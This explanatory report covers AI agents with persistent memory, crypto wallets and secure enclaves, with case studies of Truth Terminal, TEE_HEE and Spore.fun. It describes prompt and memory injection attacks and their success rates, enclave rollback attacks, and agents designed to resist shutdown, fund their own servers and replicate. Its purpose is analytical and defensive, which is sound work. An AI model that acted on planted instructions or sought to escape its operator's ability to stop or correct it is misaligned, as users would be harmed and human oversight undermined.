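# Persistent memory, wallets and secure enclaves for autonomous AI agents

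## What memory, wallets and enclaves give an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, over many steps and with little or no human approval. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and handle invoices. Most agents depend entirely on their operator, the person or company that runs them. Since about 2024, developers have given some agents resources that outlast a single conversation. A memory store is a set of files or a database where the agent saves information for later sessions. A wallet holds the keys or credentials for making payments. An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside it.

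The reasons for giving an agent memory, a wallet or an enclave are mostly mundane. An assistant that remembers nothing from earlier sessions wastes its user's time, an agent that buys data has to pay for it, and a firm that rents a server may not want the server's owner to read its files. But each resource can also take some control away from the operator, who can normally read whatever an agent has saved, refuse a payment and end the program. Whether the operator can still do these things depends on how the memory, wallet and enclave work and who set them up.

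### A plain agent

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. An ordinary program, the host process, sends the model a text containing its instructions, the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's reply requests a tool, such as a web search, the host process runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the host process ends the loop. The security paper *MemLineage* (2026) similarly describes an agent as a host process that drives a model in a loop and consults tools and memory between turns.

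The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Beyond what it learned in training, it has only the text it receives, which has a maximum length called the context window. Well before the window is full, the model's ability to recall what is in it declines as the number of tokens (word fragments) grows. Anthropic calls this "context rot". It happens partly because the model's architecture relates every token to every other, so n tokens produce n² pairs. Operators therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues in a fresh window with only the summary and a few recent files.

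Summarising an agent's memory loses information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an instruction never to call a company's production database directly. The instruction is given once, on the first day. It survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third, and the agent then calls the database directly.

Such an agent owns nothing and cannot keep itself running. The operator pays for the model calls and the server from an account in the operator's name, and can end the process at any time, which erases the contents of the context window.

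### Memory

A memory store saves part of that content somewhere else. Du writes the agent's action at step *t* and the memory it leaves behind as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first equation, the model π picks an action using the new input *x*, the current goals *g* and whatever the reading function *R* fetches from memory *M*. In the second, the function *U* updates the memory using the input, the action, the result *o* and any reward signal *r*. Besides appending entries, *U* may summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. The agent's actions determine what it saves, which in turn shapes its later actions. As Du points out, one bad entry can therefore affect many later steps.

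Some agents simply store their memories in plain text files. Others use a conventional database with fields and tables, or a vector index, which represents each entry as a list of numbers so that software can fetch the entries closest in meaning to a query. Many commercial systems combine these methods. Either fixed rules or the model determines what gets saved.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for help with a customer's complaint. The model first requests a list of the files in the memory directory, and the operator's application returns two file names, one for customer service guidelines and one for refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, and the application returns their text, which includes a rule to address customers by first name. The model then offers to help write a reply that follows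 the guidelines and asks for the details of the complaint. To save something new, the model requests a new file and supplies the text. The application executes every operation, on storage that the operator chooses and controls. When an operator switches the feature on, Anthropic adds an instruction telling the model to check the directory first and to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", because its context window might reset at any moment. On paid plans of the Claude apps, users can also ask the model to search their earlier conversations, and those searches appear as tool calls too.

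A larger context window does not replace persistent memory. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a longer window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it automatically carries over to the next. Du cites a benchmark built from tasks that depend on one another across sessions, in which agents with active memory completed over 80% of tasks and agents with only a long window completed about 45%.

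Whatever form the store takes, the host process pastes the text it retrieves into the window, next to everything else. This exposes memory to prompt injection, the planting of text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An attacker can do this directly, by typing the text into the system, or indirectly, by putting it in something the system will later process, such as a CV with a hidden sentence telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Engineers solved a similar problem in database software, SQL injection, by enforcing that separation. David C doubts that the same fix will ever work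 for language models, and advises developers to limit what the surrounding system can do, using ordinary code that the model cannot override.

Memory lets planted text influence an agent long after the agent first reads it. An agent might read a poisoned email, save a note about it, and act on the note weeks later, when the email is gone. Researchers call the planting of false notes memory injection. According to Lin and colleagues, the danger when a memory is written is that outside content is stored as if the user had endorsed it. Later, summarizing several notes into one general lesson may give a false claim more authority than it had. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

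A model has little basis for recognising a false note in a plain memory store, because the entries carry no record of where they came from. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six current models in a simulated back office over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model, such as a changed payout account in a supplier's email. On Llama 4 Maverick, 93% of the planted items later led to a wrong action, compared with 2% on Claude Haiku 5.5. Planted items usually led to a wrong action once they were saved, and the models differed mainly in what they saved when they read the documents. Haiku saved 6% of the planted items, while Llama saved all of them.

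Motwani then had the software label each entry with its source. Attack success fell to 0–1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When the software also enforced the labels, by requiring the user's confirmation before an untrusted note could trigger a payment, no planted item succeeded on five models. About 5% still succeeded on Llama, all because the simulated user approved a bad request. The planted texts were simple and were not tailored to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the undefended and label-only versions.

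When Motwani withdrew every poisoned document at the end of a run, 67% to 93% of the planted notes that the undefended agents had saved remained, because nothing linked them to the documents. An operator with full access to the files can delete any line, but must first work out which lines are false.

### Wallets

A false note in an agent's memory does more damage when the agent can spend money. Many wallets for agents use cryptocurrency, which runs on blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey by the academic consortium IC3 (the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts), compares it to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can erase anything.

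Spending money on such a ledger requires a private key, which is a very large secret number. Software uses the key to calculate an address, which works like an account number. To make a payment, the software uses the key to sign a message naming the recipient and the amount. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from it. If the signature is valid and the address holds enough money, the network carries out the transfer, whether a person, a script or a language model asked for the signature.

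This is also why an agent can have an address without proving who it is. Opening a bank account requires a legal person with documents, but any computer can create an address offline in a fraction of a second, using a random number and some arithmetic, and no registry has to approve it. Identity checks happen mainly at the exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for national currency, which is where, as Allen and colleagues note, financial regulation has chiefly applied.

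*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts signing a transaction with the other tool calls an agent makes. Most calls to a web service fetch information, and a mistake does little harm. The service issues a credential with limited rights and can cancel it. A blockchain payment is final, and a private key is a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it can spend the money. If a key leaks, no provider can cancel it, so the rightful owner can only try to move the funds before the thief does. An agent that pays the wrong account because of a planted note gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it.

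In self-custody, the operator or the agent's own program holds the wallet's key, and no company has to approve a payment. In company custody, a company holds the key and signs on request, but it can refuse, for instance because a payment breaks a spending policy that the operator has set. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, addresses a case in between. The user wants the agent to trade on its own, but the agent needs more computing power than a laptop has, so the key must be usable from a remote server that someone might break into. One proposal is to put the key and the agent's code together in an enclave. Another is to split the key into shares and run copies of the agent on several machines, which first agree on a transaction and then sign it jointly without ever assembling the whole key. The post also describes two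 other cryptographic methods, but according to the post, one is impractical for many uses and the other is very hard to apply to large models.

A reply on the same forum suggests a more practical approach, in which a cloud company's key service signs for the agent through a restricted interface and the agent never sees the key. This is probably the sensible choice for most businesses, but it lets a company cut the agent off, which an advocate of independent agents would consider a defect. The phrase "has a wallet" covers all of these arrangements.

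Bitcoin and ether fluctuate in value, which makes them awkward for an agent that has to pay bills. Stablecoins are tokens meant to keep the value of a national currency, usually the US dollar. Allen and colleagues find that x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web requests, and similar systems overwhelmingly use stablecoins. The main ones are USDC, issued by Circle, and USDT, issued by Tether. Both companies can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. So even if an agent holds its own key and needs nobody's approval to pay, a company it has never dealt with may be able to freeze its money. A developer can avoid this risk by using a decentralised stablecoin such as DAI or a volatile currency, but these options are less convenient or less stable.

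### Enclaves

On an ordinary server, a private key is safe only if the server's owner is honest. Software runs in layers, and each layer can inspect the ones above it. The operating system can read every program's memory, and the hypervisor, which divides one machine among several tenants, can read every tenant's memory. The owner controls the lowest layers, so they could copy an agent's key or rewrite its notes without the agent detecting it.

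An enclave, or trusted execution environment, blocks that view. Allen and colleagues name isolation and remote attestation as its two main properties. Isolation means that the processor prevents even the operating system and the hypervisor from reading or altering the program's memory. Recent server chips from Intel and AMD have this feature, as do several Nvidia graphics processors, on which language models run. According to the survey, the slowdown is under 7% for a small model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion, so whole models can run inside an enclave. A developer can instead put only the host process and the key in the enclave and call a model that runs elsewhere. The company serving the model then sees everything the agent sends it, and can stop replying.

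A user who creates a key and uploads it to the enclave may still have a copy. But if the program inside the enclave generates the key, and its code contains no instruction to release it, no person has seen the key and only that program can sign with it.

Outsiders cannot look inside the enclave to confirm this, so they need attestation. The chip uses a key built into the hardware to sign a certificate that identifies the code running in the enclave by a short fingerprint. Someone can check the certificate remotely and compare the fingerprint with published code. The check is much less useful if the code is secret. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent with proprietary code can prove that some code ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot show the other side whether that code deserves trust.

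Computer security distinguishes three protections that are easy to confuse when people call an agent "secure". Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the program or its data, and availability means that the program keeps running and people can reach it. An enclave is designed to provide confidentiality and integrity against attackers who work through software. Current server designs do not aim to withstand someone with physical access to the hardware, so the choice of data centre still matters. An enclave does not protect availability, because the host supplies the electricity, network connection and processor time and can withdraw any of them. If the enclave held the only copy of a wallet's key, cutting the power can make the money permanently inaccessible.

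A public blockchain has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It offers integrity and very strong availability, since no single company can switch it off, but by default everyone can read it. If an agent keeps its money on a blockchain and spends it from an enclave, one person can stop the spending by unplugging the enclave's machine, even though the blockchain itself is very hard to stop.

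Enclaves also do not fully protect an agent's memory. Allen and colleagues describe a rollback attack, in which the host interrupts the enclave and restarts it from an earlier saved state, erasing everything the agent recorded in between. The host can then give the agent different inputs than it received the first time, creating contradictory versions of its memory. Researchers have built defences in which enclaves on several machines jointly track the latest state, so that they can detect a stale copy. Others have proposed using a blockchain as the shared record of that state, though later work found that such integrations are often flawed.

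An enclave does not protect an agent against planted text. It can confirm that a post came from a particular social network, but the network's users can write what they like, and the enclave protects false notes in the agent's memory just as it protects true ones. The isolation that stops a host from corrupting the memory also stops the operator from correcting it, unless the developer has provided a way to do so.

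### Two kinds of autonomy

Companies that build wallets and payment protocols for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this among the field's misconceptions. They argue that "autonomy" has two meanings and that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous in either sense.

Intelligence autonomy, the sense of autonomy common in AI research, means that a system acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules written in advance. Execution autonomy, the sense common among blockchain developers, means that a program resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, so it keeps running even when someone tries to stop it. These developers apply the term to smart contracts, which are programs that the computers of a blockchain run jointly. Current agents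 have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down the server they run on.

On this account, a wallet automates an agent's payments, so the agent can pay without waiting for a human to approve each transaction. It doesn't make the model smarter or the server harder to shut down. Automation doesn't require a blockchain either, since agents already use conventional financial services through programming interfaces. Allen and colleagues allow a more defensible reading of the claim, that blockchain payments are harder to censor and treat a transaction from an agent like one from a person. But these are properties of the payment network, and an agent using it can still lose its server.

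This seems right about a wallet on its own, and it is a fair correction to marketing to the contrary. It is less clear how far the argument applies when an agent also has persistent memory and an enclave. An agent that can pay a second host for server time depends less on the first. An enclave keeps the first host from taking the key, and memory stored outside the machine lets a restarted copy continue where the old one stopped. Some program or person still has to start the copy, get the key to it and find a host willing to take the payment. Even so, execution autonomy seems to be a matter of degree, which depends on how many parties could stop the agent and whether any one of them could do it alone.

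### Questions to put to every case

The label "autonomous" therefore reveals little about a particular agent. Four questions reveal more.

- **Who holds the keys?** This includes anyone with a copy or a means of recovery, any company that signs on the agent's behalf, and the passwords to its other accounts. For stablecoins, the issuer's power to freeze tokens belongs here too.
- **Who pays?** Somebody covers the model calls, the server and the network fees, and it matters what happens when that money runs out.
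- **Who can change the memory?** The operator usually can, and a host may be able to roll it back. So, less obviously, can anyone whose writing the agent reads.
- **Who can stop the agent?** Candidates are the operator, the host, the company that serves the model and whoever controls the wallet.

For a plain agent, the operator is the answer to nearly all of these questions, although the host and the model's provider can also stop the agent. Once developers add resources, different questions can have different answers. For example, an agent might hold a key that no human has seen but run on a server that one person pays for by credit card.

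## Truth Terminal and TEE_HEE: who holds an agent's keys

In October 2024, news sites began calling a chatbot named Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand artist and researcher who made it, controlled its wallet and approved its posts on the social network X. Later that month, a group of developers launched TEE_HEE, another bot on X, to prove that a bot could run without a human posting for it. The developers had locked its password and wallet key in an enclave, where they could not read either one. A reader on X could not have told from the posts alone which of the two bots a human controlled.

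### The first "AI millionaire"

Truth Terminal grew out of an experiment in March 2024, in which Ayrey had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other on their own. Over more than 9,000 conversations, they produced a joke religion based on Goatse, an old internet shock image. Ayrey then trained a version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, on the chat logs and some of his own writing. The resulting model began posting on X in June, according to *Truth Terminal*, a profile on the Solana blockchain site Solana Compass. Ayrey told Zarinah Agnew in an interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the training data was only about 500 megabytes.

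Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, came across the bot that summer and negotiated a grant with it in public. The bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 "in case I get locked up", according to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. In July 2024 Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, with no conditions. The bot had also proposed a token that only people who had talked with it enough on X could buy, so users started talking to it, hoping to qualify.

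Someone else launched a token first. On 10 October an anonymous X user replied to one of the bot's Goatse posts with a link to GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus. GOAT is a memecoin, a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. Traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, and the bot posted an endorsement. Ayrey later told the BBC he let this post through after checking repeatedly and finding that the model supported GOAT every time. Andreessen said he had no part in creating GOAT and owned none.

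GOAT's market value (the token's price times the number of tokens) rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million by the time Squiffs wrote about it. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, it was just under $300 million about a week after the endorsement. It later passed $1 billion and then fell sharply. When GOAT approached $300 million, the bot's own wallet held only a little over $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

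Fans kept sending the wallet other memecoins. In January 2025 CryptoRank valued its contents at $43 million across more than 500 tokens, and the BBC later cited blockchain data showing a peak above $66 million early that year. These were paper values, since a large sale would have crashed the price of most of the tokens. In January Ayrey and the bot's financial committee sold some of its Fartcoin, a memecoin that traders had named after one of the bot's suggestions. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that they accepted an anonymous buyer's private offer so that the sale wouldn't move the market. The portfolio has since lost much of its value.

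### Who could spend the money

The bot could not spend any of it. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* raised the possibility that the bot might one day be able to sign transactions. In October 2024 Ayrey wrote on X that he managed the wallet himself. He said he would transfer it to a legal entity, a "trust or similar", and leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*.

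On 29 October attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and made about $600,000 by promoting a fake token. They did not get into the bot's account or its wallets, but the team moved the funds to new wallets afterwards. On 27 November Ayrey announced a final move to a "globally distributed multisig address", according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* (2024). A multisig address releases money only when several key holders sign, so a thief who steals one key cannot empty it. TechCrunch reported that by December transfers needed the approval of Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council.

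The legal entity has taken longer. In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. Pandey's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* reports that it could hire a team and buy graphics processors, and Ayrey's goal for the year was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity". In October 2025 the BBC still described the non-profit, now called the Truth Collective, as planned. It is meant to own the bot's assets until the law allows an AI to own things. The undated Solana Compass profile, written after the BBC's article, says the project's official wiki lists this "legal container" as in progress. The bot still posts on X, and Ayrey's research lab, funded by two venture firms and a private backer, still runs it.

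A completed trust would give the people who sign for the wallet legal duties that Ayrey and the council may not have now, but the bot would still depend on people to sign.

### Who decided what it posted

Truth Terminal's independence as a writer is harder to judge. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, October 2024) introduced it as an autonomous chatbot that produces its content independently, and Squiffs called the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". But Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* pointed out that Ayrey approved the posts. Ayrey told the BBC that the bot reads its feed and drafts replies but cannot post without him. When he thinks a reply could do harm, he has the model write alternatives and chooses the one that seems closest to its apparent aims.

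Ayrey has also said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets". Both statements can be true, because a language model can produce many different drafts from the same starting text, and someone who picks among enough of them can steer an account without writing anything. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects the "branches" himself. He added that the model had also influenced him, since its humour had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf.

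Investors in GOAT had no way to check any of this. On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and many of its followers concluded that a human had typed it. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, GOAT fell nearly 60% to $0.21 the next day, losing more than $150 million in market value, before recovering to $0.39. Ayrey explained that the bot's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate what it has read. That is plausible for a program that works by continuing text, but outsiders could not verify it.

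Statistics do not settle such questions either. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, a 2026 study, looked for hidden human control among 10,659 agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, each matched with its human owner. It used two tests based on when the agents posted. The first flagged 942 accounts (8.8%) that met at least three of four timing criteria. The second flagged 2,142 accounts (20.1%) that posted at very irregular intervals. A person could presumably avoid being flagged by the second test by scheduling posts in advance.

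Some developers have abused this uncertainty. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly altered an agent's output to advertise tokens or approve salary payments.

### What TEE_HEE kept in its enclave

TEE_HEE went online on 29 October 2024, nine days after the misspelling. Its makers came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots. In the launch post, Nous Research used Truth Terminal as an example of what it called the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Nobody could verify that Ayrey was relaying the model's words faithfully, because he held the password and the wallet key. A promise to stop using the password would not help, because a person cannot deliberately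 forget one.

The makers used a server with Intel's TDX technology, which turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The enclave held the agent loop, the ordinary code that calls the model and posts the result, in this case every 30 minutes. It also held the memory database from which the loop fetched earlier material, the passwords for the bot's X and email accounts, and the private key to an Ethereum address.

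The Ethereum key was easier to secure than the X account, because software in the enclave generated the key and there is no other way to control the address. X lets users recover lost accounts and log in from many devices, so the enclave's software had to take over the account and block all other access before the makers could claim that the bot alone controlled it. Nous Research said this would be unnecessary if X ran its login system in an enclave, or if readers attributed a post to the bot only when it was signed with the bot's key.

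The language model ran outside the enclave. For every post, the loop sent its text to OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to models run by various companies, and the makers acknowledged trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. This was a large exception to the enclave's protection, because OpenRouter or the company behind the model could have substituted a different model or altered a reply, and the enclave would have posted it. The enclave protected the bot's memory and passwords, but followers had no way to check the company that supplied the text of its posts.

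Later designs have partly closed the gap. Grigor and colleagues use Web Proofs, cryptographic records showing that a reply came from a particular web service. A call with such a proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. The proof stops the agent's host from inventing replies, but Grigor and colleagues still have to assume that the service behaves as specified. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) publish the code that makes the outside calls, so that users can see which services an agent relies on and decide whether to trust them. Running the model in an enclave as well would remove the need to trust OpenRouter.

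### Reading the certificate

The enclave requested its attestation certificate immediately after taking over the X account. Nous Research lists four important fields in the certificate. Phala, whose Dstack software ran the enclave, decoded the certificate in a separate post and most emphasized another group of fields, the runtime measurement registers. "Fingerprint" in the table means a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file it was calculated from.

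| Field | What it contains | What an outsider compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | Signatures leading back to Intel | Intel's public key |
| Hardware configuration | Whether the machine's basic firmware is up to date | A version known to be secure |
| MRTD | A fingerprint of the virtual machine's image and start-up settings | The same fingerprint, calculated from the published image |
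| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Fingerprints of the operating system and programs loaded at start-up | Published files and a log of what was loaded |
| User report data | Data chosen by the program, here the name of the X account | The name of the account in question |

The signature chain rules out forgery, as long as the signing keys in Intel's hardware stay secret. The account name in the certificate connects it to TEE_HEE. The published code requests a certificate with that name only after it has taken over the account, so the certificate is evidence that the takeover happened. This argument works only for someone who has read the code and knows that it cannot produce such a certificate any other way.

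The last register, RTMR3, records everything that the system loads after the operating system starts. It begins as a row of zeros. For each new entry $e_i$, the system combines the entry with the current value $r_i$ and calculates a new fingerprint:

$$r_{i+1} = \mathrm{SHA384}(r_i \,\|\, e_i)$$

Each value depends on all the entries before it, so nobody can remove or reorder an entry without changing the result. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* publishes the three entries for TEE_HEE and shows that they produce the value in the certificate. One entry is the fingerprint of a configuration file, which identifies the bot's program by the program's fingerprint.

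The makers could not publish the configuration file because it also contained passwords for outside services. Phala therefore supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The proof showed that a file with this fingerprint exists and that it names this program. Allen and colleagues caution that such a proof, on its own, concerns a fixed piece of code and gives no assurance that a live agent is running it. For TEE_HEE, the certificate provided that assurance, so the proof and the certificate are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

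A skilled outsider could thus confirm that genuine Intel hardware had loaded a particular published program, and that the program had taken over a particular account. Some gaps remained:

- The proof that Phala printed checks only which program the configuration file names. The file's start-up arguments and other settings stayed hidden, and these can change how a program behaves.
- Nous Research wrote that anybody could download the code and reproduce the measurement. Phala was more careful, and admitted that the operating system image was not yet fully reproducible, meaning that someone who compiled the source code might not get an identical file. An outsider had to inspect the finished image instead.
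- Phala describes the first three registers as covering the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its initial files. In the decoded certificate two of the three contain only zeros, the value of a register in which nothing has been recorded. Phala does not explain this.

The launch post also had "TODO" in three places where links to the evidence belonged. Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), a copy of the project's own description, does link to the certificate and the code. Very few of the bot's followers can have gone through all this, so most would have had to trust someone who had.

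Readers can also easily infer too much from a certificate. Within an hour and a half of the bot's start, a stranger had created a memecoin called $TEE, which soon had a nominal value of $45 million. Phala wrote that the attestation data make it easy to verify that the bot has no link to the token, and that the developers had nothing to do with it either. The published code can show that the bot does not issue or trade $TEE, but not whether a developer bought some through another wallet. The denial of the developers' involvement therefore rests on their word, though it may well be true, and Nous Research also disclaimed any token.

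A certificate also describes only one moment, so Jin and colleagues produce a new one for every reply. They study guardrails, programs that screen what an agent receives and produces. Each certificate includes a fingerprint of the user's request and the agent's answer. In tests, they altered a line of the guardrail's code, a random byte of the certificate, or the answer, and the check caught all 210 changes. Creating a certificate took about a tenth of a second. The enclave made guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower, and a server large enough to run it cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

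### Seven days and a power plug

The makers of TEE_HEE gave up control of its account only temporarily. The enclave was programmed to write the account credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that the administrator could read them and recover the account or pass it to another AI. The project's description lists irreversible transfer of control as a core requirement for true AI autonomy, but it also lists the seven-day recovery period as a security feature.

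So the bot's exclusive control of its account was due to end on about 5 November 2024. From then on a human could post as TEE_HEE, but the signature on the old certificate would still be valid. Anyone relying on the certificate had to find the timer in the code and work out when exclusive control ended. Nous Research mentions releasing only the account credentials. If the Ethereum key was never released, any money at its address would have been lost once the enclave shut down.

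The other limit was the hardware. The virtual machine had no administrator login or remote access, so the only way to interfere with the bot was to stop it. Phala claimed that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with it, but physical attacks such as TEE.fail have since cast doubt on that. The bot ran on a single machine, however, and Nous Research wrote that "we can simply pull the power plug". X could also suspend the account, and OpenRouter could stop answering its requests. A bot on a rented machine also depends on whoever pays the bill. Projects such as Spore.fun tried to remove that dependence by making agents raise their own money.

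Grigor and colleagues distinguish authentication from host-independent autonomy, a distinction that fits TEE_HEE well. Authentication means that an outsider can confirm that an output came from the declared agent. Host-independent autonomy means that the host also cannot covertly influence the agent's decisions, for instance by delaying or suppressing its messages. They achieve authentication and describe host-independent autonomy as future work. Stronger proof of identity does not make an agent independent of its host. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent whose neural network is calculated from its own private key, so that a blockchain rejects any action by a substitute network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network and needed restarting twice. Its neural network has only 416 weights, far too few for language, and Suzuki notes that an operator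 who holds the agent on one machine can still halt or seize it.

The two limits seem sensible for an experiment. Without the timed release, a hardware fault could have locked everyone out of the account permanently. During the first week, though, if the bot had posted something defamatory or fallen for a prompt injection, the makers could have cut the power but not deleted the post or changed the program.

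### Is an agent without proof only a puppet?

Nous Research concluded that an AI without a certificate proving exclusive ownership of its accounts is not an agent but "just a sophisticated puppet". This confuses being free of human interference with being able to prove it. If a developer keeps a bot's password in a drawer and never uses it, the bot acts without interference, even though nobody else can confirm it. Ayrey does interfere with Truth Terminal, but the evidence for that is his own account of how he picks its posts, not the lack of a certificate.

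The claim is more reasonable as a standard of evidence. When money depends on a bot's posts, followers should assume that the operator can step in unless they can check otherwise, and the incidents that Grigor and colleagues cite suggest that some operators will. A certificate like TEE_HEE's might have prevented the panic among GOAT's holders over a misspelling.

But even a perfect certificate would establish only which program controls the account. People chose that program's instructions, model, first memories and posting schedule. A bot written to praise its developer's own token every half hour could have the same kind of certificate as TEE_HEE if it ran in an enclave. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* offers some evidence that owners shape agents that post without them. It found that agents take on their owners' behaviour, and that excluding accounts that looked human-controlled left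 the effect virtually unchanged.

The launch post also endorses a view of AIs as genuine subjects with their own values and purposes, but the certificate provides no evidence for or against that view. The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer told the BBC that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them. If Stelzer is right, having exclusive control of a password would not give a model desires.

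Proof of control also doesn't show that an agent's goals are good. Jin and colleagues insist that their certificates don't prove safety, even though the certificates cover a guardrail, a program whose purpose is safety. One of the guardrails they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer could also study the published guardrail, find a way around it, and offer misleading financial advice with a valid certificate attached.

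In October 2024 traders were pressing Truth Terminal to promote their coins, and Ayrey said that every continuation the model produced had become "coin shilling". He said he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions from other users. He could do this because he had kept control of the bot, whereas nobody could have made such a change to TEE_HEE during its first week.

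## Spore.fun: agents that survive only if they raise money

TEE_HEE had no income of its own. On 25 December 2024 Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, launched Spore.fun, in which AI agents issued their own cryptocurrency tokens, used the proceeds to rent enclaves and, if a token did well enough, created more agents. Tong summed up the rules in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024) as "make money, survive, reproduce; otherwise, fail and perish". The stated goal was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence by letting agents evolve beyond what humans would design. Phala also had a business interest, since the agents would rent its servers.

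Most of what is known about the results comes from *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025). Hu and Rong work in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in software. Earlier programs in the field, such as Tierra and Avida, let small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a closed simulation. Each produced a burst of new forms and then stalled. Hu and Rong wanted to know whether agents exposed to real markets and real people would keep producing new forms, which the field calls open-ended evolution.

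The study followed the agents on X from January to April 2025, collecting 17,232 posts by the original agent. It also traced tokens and wallets on the Solana blockchain and included two one-hour interviews with the project's core developers. Readers can check the agent counts against public records, but the explanations often rely on what the developers said. The study also has some minor errors, such as crediting Truth Terminal with issuing GOAT, which a stranger launched.

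### The rules

Each agent ran on Eliza, an open-source program for building agents, inside an enclave that also held its wallet and X login. It first launched a memecoin on Pump.fun, a Solana site for creating and trading new tokens. According to 0xjs, a writer for the Chinese site Golden Finance, the agent bought 10.1% of its own token's supply, kept 10%, and gave the rest to ai16z, a crypto group whose founder also created Eliza. Later generations also gave 5% to their parent, so a parent profited if its offspring's tokens rose in price.

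An agent could reproduce once its token reached a fully diluted valuation of $500,000, which is the price of one token multiplied by all the tokens that could ever exist. The agent then sold some of its tokens to fund a new wallet and a new launch. The software copied the parent's "genome", a file of settings such as how often the agent posted and how its prompts were worded, and changed some of these settings at random. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes two children per successful parent, with the parent's token holders voting on the children's characteristics and purpose.

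Accounts differ on how an agent died. Chaffer and colleagues, writing in early January 2025, report that an agent died if its valuation fell below a minimum, and that its remaining assets went to its parent. Hu and Rong report that an agent had to reach $500,000 within a set time, such as 14 days, or destroy itself, and that its remaining money went to a communal treasury. The developers may have changed the rule between the two accounts. A falling market could kill an agent at any time under the first rule, but under the second, an agent that reached the target could live on as long as it could pay for its server.

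### Fourteen agents, one survivor

Six days into the project, 0xjs reported that SPORE, the original agent's token, was worth $40 million. The original agent already had two children, Adam and Eve, and four more agents were on the way. Hu and Rong eventually counted six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. Two parents could have produced only four third-generation agents under a strict two-child rule, so either the rule changed or some parents reproduced more than once.

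By the time Hu and Rong finished writing in May 2025, all 13 descendants of the original agent were dead. The original was still running, with its token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

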